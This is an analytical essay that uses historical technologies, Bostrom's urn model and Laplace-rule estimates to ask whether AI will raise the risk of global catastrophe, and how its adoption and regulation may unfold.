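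One of their examples is a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help find patients whom doctors have overlooked. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators add further delays.

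Narayanan and Kapoor think the right comparison for AI accidents is nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. A reactor accident mostly harms the country that built the reactor, so governments had little reason to race each other toward unsafe designs, and public opposition held the industry back. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis. This limit is reasonable for an essay about products, but military use created the largest dangers from the other technologies, so the essay covers little of the worst case.

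The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, argues in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that the boldest users set the pace of adoption and that hospitals buying sepsis software are among the most cautious. Doctors adopted AI without waiting for their hospitals, and 76% of those in one survey used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The group cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, after which past rates of adoption would be a poor guide to future ones.

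They also disagree about learning. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies couldn't safely let them learn by crashing. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how inefficiently past AI learned rather than a fixed limit. This is a fair point about driving, but it applies less well to drug trials, which take years partly because researchers have to wait to see how patients fare.

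### Whether AI is spreading slowly

AI systems are quickly becoming more capable. METR, an organization that tests them, measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that this length was about an hour in March 2025, is now up to 27 hours for public models, and doubles about every 3.6 months.

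Use of AI is also spreading fast. OpenAI reported in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) that it has 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven. Its chatbot, ChatGPT, had 100 million in 2023.

Both numbers are compatible with the claim of slow diffusion, which is about deeper change. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the same distinction between instant access and real integration. The economic data so far support them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour had risen 2.1% in a year, close to the average since the 1940s. Kishtainy also calls AI's contribution to productivity modest, although he thinks it may arrive faster than steam's did.

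Anthropic, however, estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate covers one company in one industry, but that industry matters most for the AI Futures Project's forecast.

Both sides could therefore be right about the areas they examined. The slow spread of AI through ordinary businesses is good evidence that neither mass unemployment nor a sudden economic boom is imminent, but it is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The atomic bomb arrived when nuclear physics had hardly affected the economy, and only one government had to adopt it.

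*AI is not normal technology* makes the related objection that gradual early effects wouldn't show that AI belongs with past technologies, because a gradual start would also fit the view that AI is different from them.

### What five cases can show

By a simple count, four of the five technologies raised the risk of the worst catastrophes in some way: industrialization, chemistry, nuclear physics and aviation. The count treats computing as the exception because its effect could go either way.

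If every underlying rate seemed equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), the chance that the next technology also raises the risk is:

(cases that raised the risk + 1) ÷ (all cases + 2) = 5/7, or 71%

The 90% interval for the underlying rate runs from 42% to 94%. Small changes in the count move the estimate a lot:

| How one counts | Raised the worst-case risk | Estimate for the next technology | 90% interval |
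|---|---|---|---|
| All except computing | 4 of 5 | 71% | 42–94% |
| Computing as well | 5 of 5 | 86% | 61–99% |
| Neither computing nor chemistry | 3 of 5 | 57% | 27–85% |
| Nuclear physics and aviation as one case | 3 of 4 | 67% | 34–92% |
| No nuclear physics, and aviation counted as harmless without it | 2 of 4 | 50% | 19–81% |

All of these choices are defensible. Governments have removed most of the threat to the ozone layer, and poison gas killed relatively few soldiers, so someone might classify chemistry differently. Aviation's worst danger comes from carrying nuclear weapons, so aviation and nuclear physics are not independent cases. Nuclear physics also barely fits the definition of a general-purpose technology.

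The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. Someone who started out as confident as if they had already seen ten cases, split evenly, would estimate 60% after seeing four of five new cases go the same way.

The selection of cases is a more serious problem. These five technologies appear in discussions of catastrophe partly because they are dangerous. A random sample would include technologies such as printing, refrigeration and the sewing machine, and would probably give a lower figure. Survivorship bias lowers the figure, since nobody would be alive to count a technology that had ended humanity. Nobody can calculate how far the two biases offset each other.

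Even if the 71% figure were reliable, it would measure only the chance that AI makes the worst catastrophes more likely, not the size of the increase.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't forget an invention.

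His main example is a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones need enriched uranium or plutonium, which only states have managed to produce. But nobody knew they would be this hard to make until physicists did the research. If an electric current through some metal and glass had been enough, millions of people could have destroyed a city, and a few of them would have wanted to. Paul Crutzen made a similar point about bromine and the ozone layer.

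Bostrom hypothesizes that there is some level of technology at which civilization almost certainly suffers devastation unless governments become far better at preventing it. He does not claim that the urn definitely contains a black ball. He counts the death of 15% of humanity as devastation, so a black ball need not kill everyone.

One natural reply is that people have drawn a great many balls and are still here. *A toy model for technological existential risk* uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace to measure how reassuring this is. After *n* harmless draws:

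chance of a black ball in the next *m* draws = *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

The result depends almost entirely on what counts as a draw:

| One draw | Harmless draws so far | Draws in the next century | Chance of a black ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| A year since 1750 | 250 | 100 | 28% |
| A year of one person's life since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% |
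| $1 billion of economic output since 1750 | 3.9 million | 38 million | 90% |

If invention grows with population or output, people will invent much more in the next century than in the past, which is why the later rows give higher figures.

Laplace's rule gives almost no initial probability to an urn with no black balls. If someone instead starts with a 50% probability that the urn has none, 250 harmless years raise that probability to 99.6%. The chance of a black ball in the next century is then about 0.1%, compared with 28% under Laplace's rule. A long run of harmless draws can therefore be very strong evidence that the urn is safe, but only for people who already took that possibility seriously.

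The argument that new technologies probably won't destroy civilization because past ones didn't works best when the new technologies resemble the old ones and any harm from the old ones would have appeared by now. It gives good reason to expect that civilization will survive another new plastic or aircraft engine. It works badly for technologies unlike any before them. Engineered pathogens and AI systems that can do research are plausible examples, because they have little in common with the thousands of machines that proved harmless. The argument also fails for slow harms, such as those of CFCs, which seemed safe for over 40 years.

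Survivorship also weakens the reply for extinction, but it matters less on Bostrom's definition, because most people could survive a black ball.

The economist Robin Hanson raises a different doubt in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, as many people claim, through guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking. This is a good challenge to anyone who treats the trend as obvious. The attacks by Aum Shinrikyo, which killed far fewer people than the cult had hoped, also support him. But a rare disaster would not show up in such a series until it happened, so the missing trend is better evidence about ordinary terrorism than about black balls.

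### The features that decided earlier outcomes

One can compare AI with past technologies on the features that seem to have determined whether people brought a danger under control, instead of asking which technology AI resembles overall.

| Feature | Poison gas | CFCs | Nuclear weapons | Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years from first harm to binding rules | 10, for a ban on use | 2, from the report of the ozone hole | 18 for a test ban, 27 for limits on arsenals | 30, from an early forecast to limits on rich countries | About 7 in Europe; no worldwide limits |
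| Number of actors | 8 countries declared stocks | A few dozen producers | 9 countries | Billions of users | A few leading developers, over a billion users |
| Substitutes | Explosives | Cheap and available | None for deterrence | Few before the 1970s, many now | People or ordinary software, for some tasks |
| Military value | Low against masked troops | Minor | Decisive | High | High |
| Visibility of damage | Immediate | Hidden for decades | Obvious if anyone uses them | Slow | Clear for crashes, disputed for social effects |

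The first row is the least certain, because "first harm" is hard to date. Counting from the first sales of CFCs gives nearly 60 years instead of two. The figure for AI runs from 2018, when a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, to 2025, when the European Union's first bans on certain uses of AI took effect. Since January 2026, California has also required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These rules came before any mass-death event from AI, which is unusual. But they mostly require disclosure, while the agreements on gas and CFCs went much further.

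The availability of substitutes and military value seem to matter most, and on both AI looks more like nuclear weapons than like poison gas or CFCs. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, according to the AI Futures Project. RAND describes competition over AI as five races between countries, including one for military power and one to manage the risks of AI, so at least some of the competition could push toward safety.

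Only a few companies make the most capable AI models, so these companies should be easier to inspect, as CFC producers were. But Makrehchi notes that models spread easily once a developer releases them, whereas a nuclear bomb needs rare materials. Narayanan and Kapoor think limits on who can have powerful AI would be impractical for this reason, and would leave many users exposed to the same flaw.

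The harms of AI are easier to see in some uses than in others. If a self-driving car hits someone, investigators can usually find out why, and the company Cruise shut down its robotaxi service after losing its license. The effects of social media algorithms are far harder to trace, and researchers still dispute them. Some dangers are visible only to the developers. For example, outsiders know about the recent cryptographic weaknesses only because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to announce them.

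Based on these features, AI will probably get rules about disclosure and consumer safety fairly early, but governments are unlikely to give up its most valuable military uses. This forecast is better supported than one based on a simple count, though it rests on only four earlier cases and five features. With so few cases, one could find a pattern in almost any set of features.

### What the past predicts well and badly

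The most reliable prediction is that AI will bring both benefits and harm. All five technologies saved lives and also caused deaths, often through the same products.

Dependence is almost as consistent a pattern. People came to rely on fertilizer, power grids and shared software before anyone had tested how they would cope without them. This could happen unusually fast with AI, because a chatbot needs no new pipes or wires in the user's home. The danger would come once hospitals and utilities had stopped training people to do the work AI had taken over, whereas even a billion occasional users could manage without it tomorrow.

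Binding international rules usually came a decade or more after the danger was clear. The Montreal Protocol is the main exception. If AI follows the usual pattern, strict worldwide limits will come after the first serious harm. That delay would be tolerable for harms like smog or car crashes, but not for a harm that nobody could recover from.

Past technologies are a poor guide to whether AI will raise or lower the risk of the worst catastrophes, and a worse guide to the size of the change. Someone in 1938 who had studied steam, chemistry and aviation could have predicted that nuclear physics would bring both cures and weapons, that some countries would come to depend on it, and that treaties would come late. But nothing in those cases suggested that nuclear weapons would soon make a global catastrophe possible.

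The effects of technologies may have a heavy tail, like those of wars and epidemics. Among the five, nuclear weapons account for most of the added danger, so an average over all five mostly reflects that one technology. A small sample can also miss the most dangerous kind. If one technology in ten were far deadlier than nuclear weapons, a random sample of five would include no such technology 59% of the time.
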